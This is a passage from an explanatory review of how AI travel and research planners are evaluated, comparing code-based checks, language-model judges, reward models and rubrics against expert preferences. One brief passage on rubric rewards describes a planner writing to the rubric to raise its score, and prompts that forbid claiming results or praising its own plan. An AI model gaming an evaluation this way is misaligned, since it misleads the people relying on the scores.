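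For the meeting, the translation requires the day's attractions to be a subset of a set that contains only "Meeting". Used as a check, this rule would correctly pass a plan that leaves the day free, because the empty set is a subset of every set. The solver probably failed because it had to schedule something on each day. Whether the check works depends on which way round the model happened to write the comparison. If the rule had required "Meeting" to be among the day's attractions, as it required "Jiuzhaigou" to be among the hotels, an empty day would fail.

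Translation matters even for the formulaic requests in *TravelPlanner*. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes the solver that reached 97% there. In an earlier version, the language model worked directly from the user's sentence. Having the model first summarise the request in JSON raised the final pass rate on the validation requests from 93.3% to 98.9% with GPT-4, and from 66.7% to 84.4% with Mistral Large. The paper attributes the gain to the clearer representation of the request, which suggests that mistranslation had caused many of the earlier failures.

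### Rules that travellers don't share

A correctly coded rule can still reject plans that most travellers would consider feasible. Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents*, criticise "odd rules" in *TravelPlanner*. A plan fails if the traveller eats at the same restaurant twice. It also fails if the traveller eats at an airport, because everything in the plan must come from the database. Tourists do both on feasible trips.

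To see how much the rules mattered, Zhang, Goh and colleagues ran their planner, a team of cooperating language-model agents, on 308 three-day requests from the test set, with and without a hint that explained them. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, the final pass rate was 22.4% without the hint and about 40% with it. (The paper gives 42.68% as the average with the hint, but that is also its figure for the hardest group of requests, and the results for the three groups average 40.3%.)

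The hint hardly changed the share of plans that met all the user-stated requirements (from 46.1% to 45.1%), but it raised the share that passed every commonsense check from 29.5% to 50.0%. So nearly all of the improvement came from knowing the benchmark's conventions. The size of the effect is uncertain. On a separate set of 60 validation requests, the hint raised the final pass rate only from 31.7% to 33.3%, and the researchers ran each request once.

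Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that their criteria rest on their own consensus. Their prompts for two of the four planning methods included an instruction to make meals diverse, but the prompt for the simplest method didn't. The sample itinerary used to show the format in these prompts has breakfast at the Olive Tree Cafe on the second day and lunch there on the third, so it would fail the benchmark's own rule against repeating restaurants.

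### What users ask for

Checks on user-stated requirements are of little use when users state few requirements. Most users in the Trip.com logs behind *TripScore* either gave only the destinations and trip length or wrote a request in their own words.

For minimal requests, code can check almost nothing beyond feasibility. Free-form requests contain demands, but a person or program must first translate them into rules, with the risks described above. Only users who tick boxes on the service's checklist supply constraints that code can check directly. *TravelPlanner* and similar benchmarks concentrate on these checklist requests, which made up less than a quarter of the traffic.

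The logs come from one company's service and partly reflect its interface. A chatbot that offers no checklist would presumably get more free-form requests.

*TripScore* covers only part of what these users wanted. The minimal requests didn't state any preferences, so Qu and colleagues added some from a fixed list, such as a budget style or a pace, to have preferences to score. They excluded free-form requests that were very short or mentioned attractions outside the database. Scoring the remaining free-form requests still depends heavily on the judge, and the ranking of planners changes drastically without its scores.

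What rules can check also depends on the available data. *ATLAS* (2025) tests its planning system on a version of *TravelPlanner* that replaces the frozen database with live web search. Search results rarely include a property's room type or house rules, so the researchers dropped both constraints from the evaluation. They also had no database to check venue names against, so they used a language-model judge to verify that each detail in the plan exists on the web.

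### Error rates in mathematics

Good estimates of how often travel checks are wrong are hard to find, but researchers have measured how often similar checks are wrong in mathematics. A rule-based *verifier* uses handwritten rules to decide whether a model's final answer is equivalent to a reference answer.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematical datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then tested three widely used verifiers on a subset of the responses. They measured *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts.

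Precision was above 99%, so nearly all the answers the verifiers accepted were correct. Average recall was only 86%, so they rejected about one correct answer in seven. Recall was 78% on the hardest of the four datasets, and one verifier's recall was 47% on a set of general science questions.

The rejected answers often gave the right quantity in a different form, such as "3 hours" where the reference had "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) identifies natural language in the answer or the reference as the main cause of such rejections. Huang and colleagues also found that recall fell as the answering models got stronger, because stronger models solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms.

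The low recall probably also applies to the parts of a travel check that match text. Looking up a hotel by name is much like recognising an equivalent answer, which is why the Jiuzhaigou rule failed. Low recall shouldn't be a problem for arithmetic on structured fields, such as checking whether 10:00 is before the opening time. A plan also has to pass many checks at once, so checks that each rarely reject a good plan can together reject a large share of good plans.

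The high precision is much less likely to transfer to plans. In mathematics, an answer that matches the reference is almost certainly right, but a plan that breaks none of the rules can still be wrong in ways the rule writers didn't anticipate. False acceptances may well be the larger problem for travel plans, and we can't estimate how large from Huang and colleagues' figures.

### Possible repairs

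One response is a richer constraint language, like the one in *ChinaTravel*, which improves coverage but doesn't ensure that the translation is right. The language's times and comparisons could already express a sensible rule for overnight trains, such as leaving before midnight and arriving after 05:00 the next day, but the translator wrote a different rule. Qu and colleagues adapted the language to their data, tried extensive prompt engineering and allowed many retries, but the solver still failed on nearly all the free-form requests.

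Benchmark designers also have people review the tasks. Experts checked that every request in *DeepPlanning* is clear and has a reachable solution. Xu and colleagues inspected each request by hand, then discarded any that a strong planner's attempts showed to be unsolvable. These reviews catch ambiguous requests and impossible tasks, but they are a weak test for false rejections, because one good plan passing doesn't show that other good plans would pass.

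Qu and colleagues had 203 travel experts compare 1,468 pairs of plans, but all the plans had already passed the format and commonsense checks. Their judgements therefore can't show whether those checks rejected good itineraries. Reviewing rejected plans would be a better test.

A third response is to call a judge only when the rule can't decide. *SearchArt* (2026), a report by a Huawei Cloud team on training models to answer questions by searching the web, calls this "rule-first, judge-fallback". Code first compares the answer $y$ with a reference solution $y^*$, by exact match, numerical consistency or equality of sets. The reward for answering question $q$ correctly is then

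$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the rules confirm that } y \text{ matches } y^* \\ \text{Judge}(q, y, y^*) & \text{if the rules are inconclusive} \end{cases}$$

where the judge returns a number between 0 and 1. The rules count as inconclusive when, for example, the answer paraphrases the reference, uses another name for the same person or place, or is in a different language.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar combination on mathematics, in which a language model rechecked only the answers that the rules had rejected. It raised recall by about 3 percentage points over the rules alone and kept precision above 98%. The improvement was modest partly because the models also made mistakes. One 7-billion-parameter model accepted 59% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, but 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

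*SearchArt* applies this design to questions with a reference answer, but most travel requests have none. A travel version would need checks that can return pass, fail or inconclusive. If the database lists the museum as closed on Mondays, Plan B fails, and a judge should not be able to overrule that. If the program can't find a hotel called "Jiuzhaigou", the result is inconclusive, and a judge could decide whether the user meant the InterContinental Resort Jiuzhaigou Paradise. A judge could handle lunch at an airport in the same way.

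Such a fallback can correct false rejections but not false acceptances, because plans that pass the rules never go to the judge. The $3,000 trip on a $2,000 budget would still be accepted. So would Plan A, because no rule checks whether it includes the castle and the harbour.

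## How does a language model score what rules cannot express?

Plan A passes every check but leaves out everything the city is known for. To catch faults like this, researchers give a language-model judge the plan, scoring instructions, and usually the request. The judge returns a rating, a choice between plans, or answers to a list of questions. The faults it can detect depend largely on what the researchers give it.

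### Rating one plan on a scale

In *TripScore*, Qu and colleagues have the judge rate the itinerary's landmark coverage from 1 (no classic attractions) to 5 (all of them). The judge also lists important sights that are missing and explains its rating. To rate variety, it estimates how much of the itinerary is repetitive. A rating of 5 means little or no repetition, 3 means about 40%, and 1 means more than 80%.

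Five of Plan A's six visits (83%) are to small picture galleries, so the plan should get a 1 for variety unless the city is famous for its galleries. It should also score low on landmarks, and the list of missing sights should include the castle and the harbour.

The landmark prompt doesn't include the user's request or a list of the destination's sights. The judge has to rely on its training to identify the famous sights, which is probably easier for Beijing than for a small town. A plan that skips the usual tourist sights would also get a low landmark rating, even if the traveller asked to avoid them.

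A third rating, for free-form requests, can make up for this. The judge reads the request together with the itinerary and considers ten aspects, including destination, schedule, pace and budget. It gives 5 to a plan that meets every requirement and exceeds expectations, 3 to one that meets most requirements, and 1 to one that is irrelevant to the request. The judge can check a request such as "Leave Tuesday free for my meeting" directly against the itinerary, so nobody has to translate it into a formal rule.

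The prompts also differ in where they place the score. For landmarks and variety, they ask for the score before the explanation. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so unless it reasons beforehand, it chooses a score and then justifies it. For request fulfilment, the judge writes its feedback before the score, which is probably better.

Qu and colleagues convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 in two different ways. For landmarks and variety they use

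$$S = \frac{\text{rating} - 1}{4},$$

and for request fulfilment they multiply the rating by 0.2.

| Judge's rating | Landmarks and variety | Request fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not available | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest rating for variety therefore scores 0, but a plan unrelated to the request still scores 0.2 on how well it fulfills the request.

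### Why an empty request scores zero

The judge gives a rating of 0 when the user provided no specific information, as in "Plan a trip for me". According to the prompt, any itinerary then counts as meeting the user's needs, yet the formula turns this rating into a score of 0, the lowest possible. A good plan for such a request therefore scores lower than an irrelevant plan for a detailed request, which gets 0.2. Perhaps the 0 was meant as a code for "not applicable", but the published formula has no exception for it.

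Scoring empty requests as zero can distort averages. Suppose a planner scores 0.8 on every specific request, and 10 of the 100 requests in a test are empty. Its average is 0.72 with the zeros, 0.80 if the researchers leave out the empty requests, and 0.82 if they give them full marks. A drop from 0.80 to 0.72 between two tests might therefore mean only that the second test had more empty requests.

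The zeros can't change the ranking of two feasible plans for the same request, as long as the judge applies the rule to both. They also can't change the ranking of two planners that produce a feasible plan for every request in the same test. If the second planner scores 0.7 on specific requests, replacing the zeros with full marks raises its average from 0.63 to 0.73 and the first planner's from 0.72 to 0.82, a gain of 0.1 for both.

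The ranking can change when planners differ in how often they pass the feasibility gate. Request fulfilment is worth up to 1.4 points of the total reward on free-form requests. A planner that handles empty requests well loses those points on each one, while a planner that fails the gate has no quality credit to lose. When scores are close, this could put the less reliable planner ahead. An inconsistent judge could also give one plan a 0 and another a 5 for the same vague request.

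The problem is probably rare in *TripScore* itself, because Qu and colleagues excluded requests of fewer than 10 words, and "Plan a trip for me" has five. It would probably be more common if a developer reused the prompt on unfiltered requests. Giving these plans full marks or leaving the rating out of the average would fix it.

### Choosing between two plans

Qu and colleagues also tested judges that assess a whole plan at once, instead of combining rules with separate ratings. The point-wise judge reads the request and one itinerary and returns only a number from 0 to 100. Its prompt lists format, common sense, soft qualities and the user's preferences in order of priority, and describes five score bands. For example, a plan in the 70–85 band is largely complete with occasional minor flaws.

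Judges often gave two plans the same score despite the wide scale. The accuracy figures with and without ties imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 tied about 6% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 about 30%. In all these pairs, a clear majority of experts preferred one plan.

The pair-wise version avoids ties. The judge reads the request and both itineraries, rejects a plan with severe violations of the hard constraints, and then compares the soft qualities and preferences. If that doesn't settle the choice, it picks the clearer and more executable plan. It replies only "Route A" or "Route B", without explaining the choice or indicating whether it was close. One comparison shows only which of two plans is better, so a developer who wants to know how good a plan is needs more comparisons.

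Both prompts list opening hours among the hard constraints, but they provide only the request and the itinerary and instruct the judge not to use outside information. Unless Plan B mentions that the museum closes on Mondays, the judge can't take the closure into account without breaking that instruction. It would probably choose Plan B for its castle, harbour and concert.

### Comparing a plan with a real itinerary

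A judge can also compare two plans and rate each. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares generated plans with itineraries from online travel agencies. The benchmark covers 40 Chinese cities and has 703 test requests. The judge reads the request and both itineraries, compares their experiences, pace, food, accommodation, transport and cost, and then rates each from 1 to 5.

The real itinerary gives the judge a standard for comparison, which it would lack if it rated a plan alone. The prompt also lets the judge accept a slightly higher cost if it buys better experiences, and discourages strict cost-cutting that spoils them. A budget rule would need a fixed tolerance to do anything similar.

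Judges may favour whichever plan comes first, or have other biases of their own. Shen and colleagues therefore use two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, swap the positions of the plans, and average the results. Both models are also planners in the experiment, so each sometimes judges its own plans.

The comparison also favours the real itineraries because Shen and colleagues had a language model write each request to fit one, including the types of attraction, the cuisine and the pace. The real plan is therefore almost guaranteed to suit the request, while a generated plan has to match preferences taken from the real one. Swapping the positions of the two plans doesn't remove this advantage.

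In this evaluation, real plans averaged 4.19 and plans by o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, averaged 3.68. The judges preferred o1-mini's plan to the real one in 23.2% of cases. Given how the requests came about, travellers with independent wishes would probably be equally happy with the generated plan more often than that.

### A small model trained on preferences

Shen and colleagues also trained a *reward model*, a model that reads a request and a plan and returns a single number. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model far smaller than the usual judges. The reward model learns from pairs of plans in which one is labeled "preferred", without being given any criteria.

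To build a pair, Shen and colleagues took a request $x$ and used its own itinerary as the preferred plan, $y_c$. They then searched for another request with very similar wording and the same departure city, destination and length of trip. The itinerary that belonged to this other request became the less preferred plan, $y_r$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

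averaged over all the pairs. Here $r_\theta$ is the model's score, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first plan is the preferred one. If both plans get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred plan is 2 points ahead, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. Only differences matter, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

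The labels record which itinerary each request came from, so the model learns to recognise when an itinerary matches a request. No traveller chose between the plans. Both itineraries in a pair are real and presumably competent, so the training data has no pairs that include a badly made plan or one generated by a language model. The benchmark, however, uses the model to compare generated plans with real ones.

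The reward model and the judges ranked some planners differently. The table shows how often each preferred the generated plan to the real one.

| Planner | Judges | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| o1-mini | 23.2% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5% | 20.8% |

The judges ranked o1-mini first and GPT-4o last, and the reward model reversed that order. The judges' written analyses could help someone investigate the disagreement, but the reward model produces no explanation. For the benchmark's final measure, Shen and colleagues count a plan as matching human quality if it passes the rule-based checks and either the judges or the reward model prefers it. This misses fewer good plans than relying on one method, but it lets more bad ones through.

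### Judging a conversation

Many users reveal what they want only when someone asks. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, test this with TravelBench, a benchmark built from requests to Amap, Alibaba's map service. It has 500 requests that a planner can answer directly, 500 that require a conversation, and 100 that are impossible with the available tools and information. For the impossible requests, code checks whether the planner's first reply contains a fixed tag meaning "unsolved", and a judge scores the rest.

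In the conversations, a language model plays the user and answers from a hidden profile. The judge, Gemini-3-Flash-preview, reads the whole exchange, including the planner's searches and their results. It can therefore check whether a quoted train fare came from a search or from the planner's imagination. It uses the same four criteria for every conversation:

- **Reasoning and planning:** the planner chose suitable tools and gave them correct inputs.
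- **Extraction:** it used the results accurately and invented nothing.
- **Presentation:** the answer is clear, concise and useful.
- **User interaction:** it asked only necessary questions, and as few as possible.

The judge writes its reasoning for each criterion before choosing one of five labels, from "Very Poor" to "Excellent", which count as 1 to 5. Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning first made the scores more accurate. They average the four numbers, subtract 1 and divide by 4. (Direct answers have no score for interaction, so they average three.)

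In one conversation, a user wanted to drive from Foshan to Dali, a trip of about 1,640 km. The planner produced a three-day route but assumed the user was leaving that day instead of asking. The judge gave it 3 for planning and 3 for interaction. A rule could check the driving times, but it would be hard to write one that identifies which missing facts the planner should ask about.

The criteria overlap, so one mistake can lower several scores, and those scores are not independent evidence. The prompt includes a worked example in which a planner invents a flight to Xishuangbanna. The judge rates planning, extraction and interaction "Very Poor". It rates presentation "Poor" because clear formatting made the false information more misleading. The average is 1.25, which converts to 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1, a reasonable penalty for an invented flight.

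The judge's input also excludes the user's hidden profile. The judge can assess whether the planner's questions were sensible, but not whether the planner missed a preference that would have changed the answer.

### A judge for the judge

Cheng and colleagues add a second step, a *meta-judge*, to catch errors in the first evaluation. The same model reads the conversation and the first judge's ratings and reasons, then rates the quality of that evaluation from 1 to 5. They multiply the conversation's score by this rating divided by 5. If the first score is 0.9 and the meta-judge rates the evaluation 4, the score falls to 0.72.

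The prompt tells the meta-judge to look for ratings that are too low as well as too high, but the multiplier can never exceed 1. If the first judge is unfairly harsh and the meta-judge notices, the planner loses even more. Cheng and colleagues say that they intend the step only to correct generous scores. When they read the penalised conversations in a sample from GPT-5.1, most contained invented facts that the first judge had missed. The step affected about 3% of the sample. (The text reports 50 penalties in 1,500 conversations, but the published counts show 39 in 1,489.)

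To test how stable the scores were, Cheng and colleagues had the judge score the same answers from four planners three times. Each planner's overall score, out of 100, varied with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02. When the planners also redid their answers, the standard deviation rose to between 0.19 and 0.81, so most of the variation came from the planners and the simulated conversations.

Such close agreement is partly due to running the judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Averaging over many conversations can also hide changes in individual scores. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can repeat the same mistake every time, and that scores are directly comparable only if they come from the same judge model.

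### Rules for the outcome, a judge for the process

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, uses code to score much of what TravelBench leaves to the judge. It simulates group chats in which a planner has to arrange one trip for several people. Of its 650 tasks, 77.4% contain at least one conflict between group members, such as incompatible wishes about where to go or how much to spend.

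Each simulated user has a hidden table of things they require, prefer, avoid or reject. The planner fills in its own version of each table during the conversation, and a third version records any compromises the users accept. Code can count how many preferences the planner discovered and calculate how well the final itinerary satisfies each person, using points for each level of preference. Code can do this only because the researchers generated the users' preferences as structured data.

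The judge scores the process: invented facts, use of tools, interaction with the users, handling of conflicts, and "plan humanization", such as suitable accommodation for elderly travellers or children. Cheng and colleagues tell the judge not to score anything the code already covers, such as formatting, consistent times or exact numbers.

That instruction prevents a fault from counting twice. *TripScore*, however, can penalize a badly paced trip twice, because its variety prompt has the judge consider whether the pace is reasonable, and a rule already scores how full each day is.

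Splitting the scoring between rules and a language-model judge also keeps a pleasant conversation from hiding a useless plan. Every planner in the experiments produced a valid itinerary in fewer than 12% of tasks, but a judge that read only the chat might have thought they did much better.

### Research plans and yes-or-no rubrics

Unlike an itinerary, a research plan usually has very little that code can check. Code could confirm that the plan has a methods section, but no database lists the correct way to run an experiment nobody has done.

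A rubric written for a single request can make the judge's task more definite. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the prompt for writing a research plan can include the grading rubric. When it does, the planner must address every item in the rubric without mentioning the items directly. The plan must also account for all constraints and confounders (outside factors that could produce a misleading result) and explain how and why to carry out each step.

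Here is an invented example. A group of clinics wants to test whether text-message reminders persuade more patients to get a flu vaccination. A yes-or-no rubric might ask:

1. Does the plan decide at random who receives reminders?
2. Does it justify the number of patients?
3. Does it account for patients who get vaccinated elsewhere?
4. Does it state when to count the vaccinations?

The judge reads the request, the plan and the rubric, and answers each question. If $a_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $w_i$ is the weight of question $i$, the score is

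$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

With equal weights, a plan that fails only the third question scores 0.75, and the researcher knows what is missing. A rating of 4 out of 5 for "quality" would give much less information.

The rubric sets in advance which properties count and how much weight each gets. The judge answers the same questions about every plan for the same request, so it can't reward one plan for its statistics and another for its elegant introduction.

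A judge answering a yes-or-no question about a plan still has to decide what deserves a yes. For example, one plan might state, "We will account for vaccinations elsewhere," while another might propose matching the patients against a regional vaccination register. A lenient judge would accept both, but a strict one would accept only the second. The judge also has to decide whether such a register is likely to exist and whether the plan's steps work together.

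A specific rubric can reject good ideas that its writer didn't expect. Suppose a plan introduces reminders at one clinic after another, as each clinic's software becomes ready. This might be the only practical design, and a careful analysis could still produce useful evidence, but the answer to the first question is no. A broader question, such as "Does the plan provide a fair comparison?", would allow the design but leave more to the judge.

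A planner that is given the four questions can also write for the rubric by including a sentence about each. A high score is then weaker evidence that it would have raised these problems unprompted. The prompt in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* guards against some of the cruder tactics by forbidding the planner to claim that it already has results, praise its own plan, or declare that the plan meets the requirements.

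## How reliable are the judge's scores?

A judge's scores can be reliable in three senses. A score is *repeatable* if the judge gives the same plan that score again. It *agrees with people* if it matches what human readers prefer. It is *valid* if it measures what the designers care about, such as whether the traveller would have a good trip. A judge that always preferred the longer of two plans would be perfectly repeatable. It might agree with people fairly often, since longer plans tend to contain more, but it wouldn't be a valid measure of quality.

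Repeatability is the easiest to achieve. At temperature 0, the TravelBench judge gave almost identical overall scores three times in a row. To measure agreement, researchers have to pay people to read plans. The best evidence of agreement comes from the travel experts who helped calibrate *TripScore*. Validity is even harder to establish, because those experts read the itineraries but didn't take the trips.

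### Measuring agreement

Two people who choose at random will still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each picks each option. Suppose two readers compare 100 pairs of plans and agree on 70. If each picks the first plan half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4. If each picks the first plan 80% of the time, they would agree on 68 pairs by chance, and kappa is only 0.06.

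*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings. For every pair of items, it asks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order, $D$ are in opposite orders and there are $N$ pairs in total, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If experts rank four planners W, X, Y, Z and a judge ranks them X, W, Y, Z, five of the six pairs match and tau is 0.67. (Some versions of tau treat ties differently.)

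For separate pairs of plans, tau gives little information beyond accuracy. A scorer that is right on 60% of pairs and wrong on 40% has a tau of 0.2.

### What the travel experts preferred

Qu and colleagues had GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B write itineraries for 3,000 requests. They kept the 1,468 pairs in which both plans passed the format and commonsense checks. The 203 experts were professional trip designers with at least two years' experience, and they judged only destinations they knew. For each pair, three experts each chose the first plan, the second, or neither.

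Even experts often disagree about which of two workable itineraries is better. Two experts gave the same answer 71.69% of the time, and all three agreed on 59.00% of itinerary pairs. This implies that they split two to one on about 38% of pairs and gave three different answers on about 3%. Cohen's kappa was 0.54, usually described as moderate agreement.

Qu and colleagues then took the experts' majority vote as the right answer and dropped the pairs without a clear winner. They tested the point-wise judge, the pair-wise judge and the hybrid score, which combines rules with a few ratings from a judge. The table shows how often each picked the experts' choice. The third column is calculated from the first two, counting each tie as half a point.

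| Judge model | Point-wise, ties count as errors | Point-wise, ties excluded | Point-wise, ties settled by coin toss | Pair-wise | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.42% | 57.06% | 55.9% | 54.46% | 56.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.19% | 62.04% | 58.4% | 57.75% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.17% | 61.24% | 59.4% | 60.09% | 61.22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.64% | 60.77% | 59.2% | 58.22% | 60.29% |
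| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.43% | 54.55% | 54.3% | 54.46% | 57.84% |

The main result is that the hybrid gets 60.29% of pairs right with Gemini 3 Flash, about ten more in every hundred than the 50% expected by chance. The hybrid also has an advantage in this test because its weights come from the same collection of expert votes used to test it.

The uncertainty is large. Qu and colleagues estimated it with a *bootstrap*, which resamples the data many times and recalculates the result each time. The 95% interval runs from 53.4% to 66.7%. It excludes 50%, so the score is very probably better than chance, but it includes the results of all five pair-wise judges.

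The interval is also suspiciously wide. It is supposed to be based on all 1,468 pairs, which should give an interval of about 58% to 63%. The reported width fits a sample of about 210 pairs, as do several percentages in the table (92 out of 213 is 43.19%, and 128 out of 213 is 60.09%). The comparison therefore probably used only a held-out part of the data. If so, the hybrid's lead over the pair-wise judge with Gemini 3.1 Pro (61.22% to 60.09%) is a difference of two or three pairs of plans.

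### How ties change the ranking

Claude Opus 4.6's rank among the point-wise judges depends on how ties are counted. It scored the experts' choice higher in about 43% of pairs, lower in 26%, and gave both plans the same score in 30%. Counting ties as errors makes it the least accurate point-wise judge, at 43.19%, which is worse than a coin toss. Excluding ties raises its accuracy to 62.04%, the highest in the table.

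Neither number is a fair comparison. Counting ties as errors penalizes a judge as much for scoring two plans equally as for preferring the worse one, while leaving ties out lets a judge avoid being tested on hard pairs by giving both plans the same score. Someone who has to choose a plan could toss a coin when the scores are equal, which would give Claude 58.4% on average.

With ties settled this way, every point-wise judge comes within 1.5 percentage points of the same model's pair-wise result. Ties therefore explain most of the point-wise judges' apparent weakness. The hybrid still beats the coin-toss figure for all four models tested, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. It rarely ties because it adds up many separate numbers.

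Even a scorer with 60% accuracy can be useful for comparing planners over many requests. Suppose experts would prefer planner X to planner Y in 70% of pairs, and the scorer is right 60% of the time whoever wrote the plan. X then wins

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54,$$

or 54% of the comparisons. The gap is much smaller than it should be, but X is still ahead, and a thousand pairs would usually be enough to detect it. This only works if the scorer's errors have nothing to do with which planner wrote the plan. If the judge likes long plans and Y writes long plans, testing more requests just makes the wrong answer look more certain.

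### The "human ceiling"

Qu and colleagues also describe their 60.29% as about 82.1% of the human ceiling. They reason that even a perfect scorer would sometimes disagree with experts, because experts make mistakes.

Their model assumes that each pair has one true answer out of three (first plan, second plan or neither). An expert gives the true answer with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Two experts agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake, so their rate of agreement is

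$$A_{\text{pair}} = r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{2}.$$

Setting this to the observed 0.7169 gives $r = 0.839$, which is the ceiling. If the scorer finds the true answer with probability $m$, it should agree with an expert at the rate

$$A_{\text{model}} = m r + \frac{(1-m)(1-r)}{2}.$$

Setting this to 0.6029 gives $m = 0.689$. Dividing 0.689 by 0.839 gives 0.821.

This over-corrects. The second formula is for agreement with a single expert, who is wrong 16% of the time, but the scorer's 60.29% is agreement with a majority vote. Under the same model, at least two of three experts find the true answer with probability

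$$r^3 + 3r^2(1-r) = 0.931,$$

and at least two settle on the same wrong answer with probability 0.037. When there is a majority, it is therefore right about 96% of the time. Using 0.962 instead of 0.839 in the second formula gives $m = 0.619$. The noise in the labels explains less than 2 points of the scorer's errors, whereas the published calculation adds more than 8.

The 82.1% figure is also much less impressive than it sounds. A coin toss agrees with the labels 50% of the time, which the published method would report as 66% of the human ceiling.

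It is better to compare the scorer with a fourth expert, who would agree with the majority of the other three on about 81% of pairs if the model is right. The scorer's 60% is about a third of the way from chance (50%) to that level. This comparison is rough, partly because the experts had three options and the scorer effectively has two.

A deeper problem with assuming one true answer is that the minority may not be mistaken. Perhaps 84% of experts really prefer one plan and the others have different tastes. The votes would look the same, but there would be no noise to remove. Qu and colleagues find that their model correctly predicts how often all three experts agree (about 59%), but differing tastes would produce the same rate.

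### A smaller human check

Shen and colleagues also checked their scoring against human rankings of 100 plans by DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o1-mini. Their two language-model judges had a precision of 72.22% and a recall of 61.90%. Presumably, a pick counted as correct if people also ranked that plan above the real itinerary.

The percentages fit very small counts. If people preferred 21 of the generated plans, the judges picked 18 plans and were right about 13, while the small reward model picked 19 and was right about 11. The benchmark's final measure accepts a plan if either method picked it. On that assumption, it accepts 31 plans and is right about 19, which raises recall to 90.48% but lowers precision to 61.29%.

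With only 18 picks, the judges' true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to almost 90%. The result is encouraging, but we can't tell from it whether these judges are better than the ones in the expert study, which were given a different task.

### Where a judge loses to simple code

The experts' choices are partly a matter of taste. Instruction following is a more objective test, because one can check, for example, whether a response has fewer than 200 words.

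For VERIF, Peng and colleagues compared code and judges on IFBench, a set of 444 pairs from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025). Each item has an instruction with several constraints and two responses written by GPT-4o. The task is to pick the response that satisfies every constraint over the one that breaks at least one.

Here, as in instruction following, "hard" constraints cover length, format and keywords, and "soft" constraints cover style and content. The columns show accuracy when the worse response breaks only hard constraints, when it breaks only soft ones, and overall.

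| Method | Hard | Soft | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge alone (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Judge alone (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Scoring style and content with the judge and everything else with code works better than using either alone, because each is much better than the other at its part. The judge did worst on length and keywords, probably because language models are bad at counting.

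Many of these numbers are below 50%, which is odd when there are only two responses to choose from. Ties are again the most likely explanation. A method that passes or fails both responses picks no winner and gets no credit. For example, code that checks only length can't separate two responses that differ in style. The table is therefore useful for comparing the methods, but it doesn't mean that a judge is worse than random guessing.

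The judges are also old, as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct dates from 2024 and QwQ-32B from early 2025. Other models of that period did much better on the same pairs under a different procedure, scoring the responses or comparing them directly. In the earlier paper, Peng and colleagues report results that average 70% for o3-mini and 61% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was right on 85.1% of pairs when the worse response broke at least three constraints, but on only 54.4% when it broke one. Judges are good at spotting a bad response but much worse at separating two decent ones, which may be part of why the travel experts' pairs were so difficult.

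A second test in that paper compared its full system, which uses a reward model, a fact checker and automatically written code, with the same system without the code. The full system picked the right response in 75.5% of pairs, and accuracy fell to 60.4% without the code. A judge from late 2026 would probably make fewer counting errors and narrow the gap, but there is little reason to have a language model count words when one line of code can do it.

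### Long records of an agent's work

Some judges, like the one in TravelBench, have to read the full record of a planner's work, not just the finished itinerary. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on such records with a benchmark called Plan-RewardBench.

It has 1,171 pairs of *trajectories*, which are complete records of an agent's messages, its calls to tools such as a search engine, and the tools' replies. Both trajectories in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools. The pairs cover four skills: planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and recognising when no tool will help.

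About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by various models. The others contain deliberate faults, such as a wrong budget figure, a forgotten constraint or a failed call that the agent repeats unchanged. In most categories the better and worse trajectories have almost the same average length, so a judge can't succeed just by choosing the longer one.

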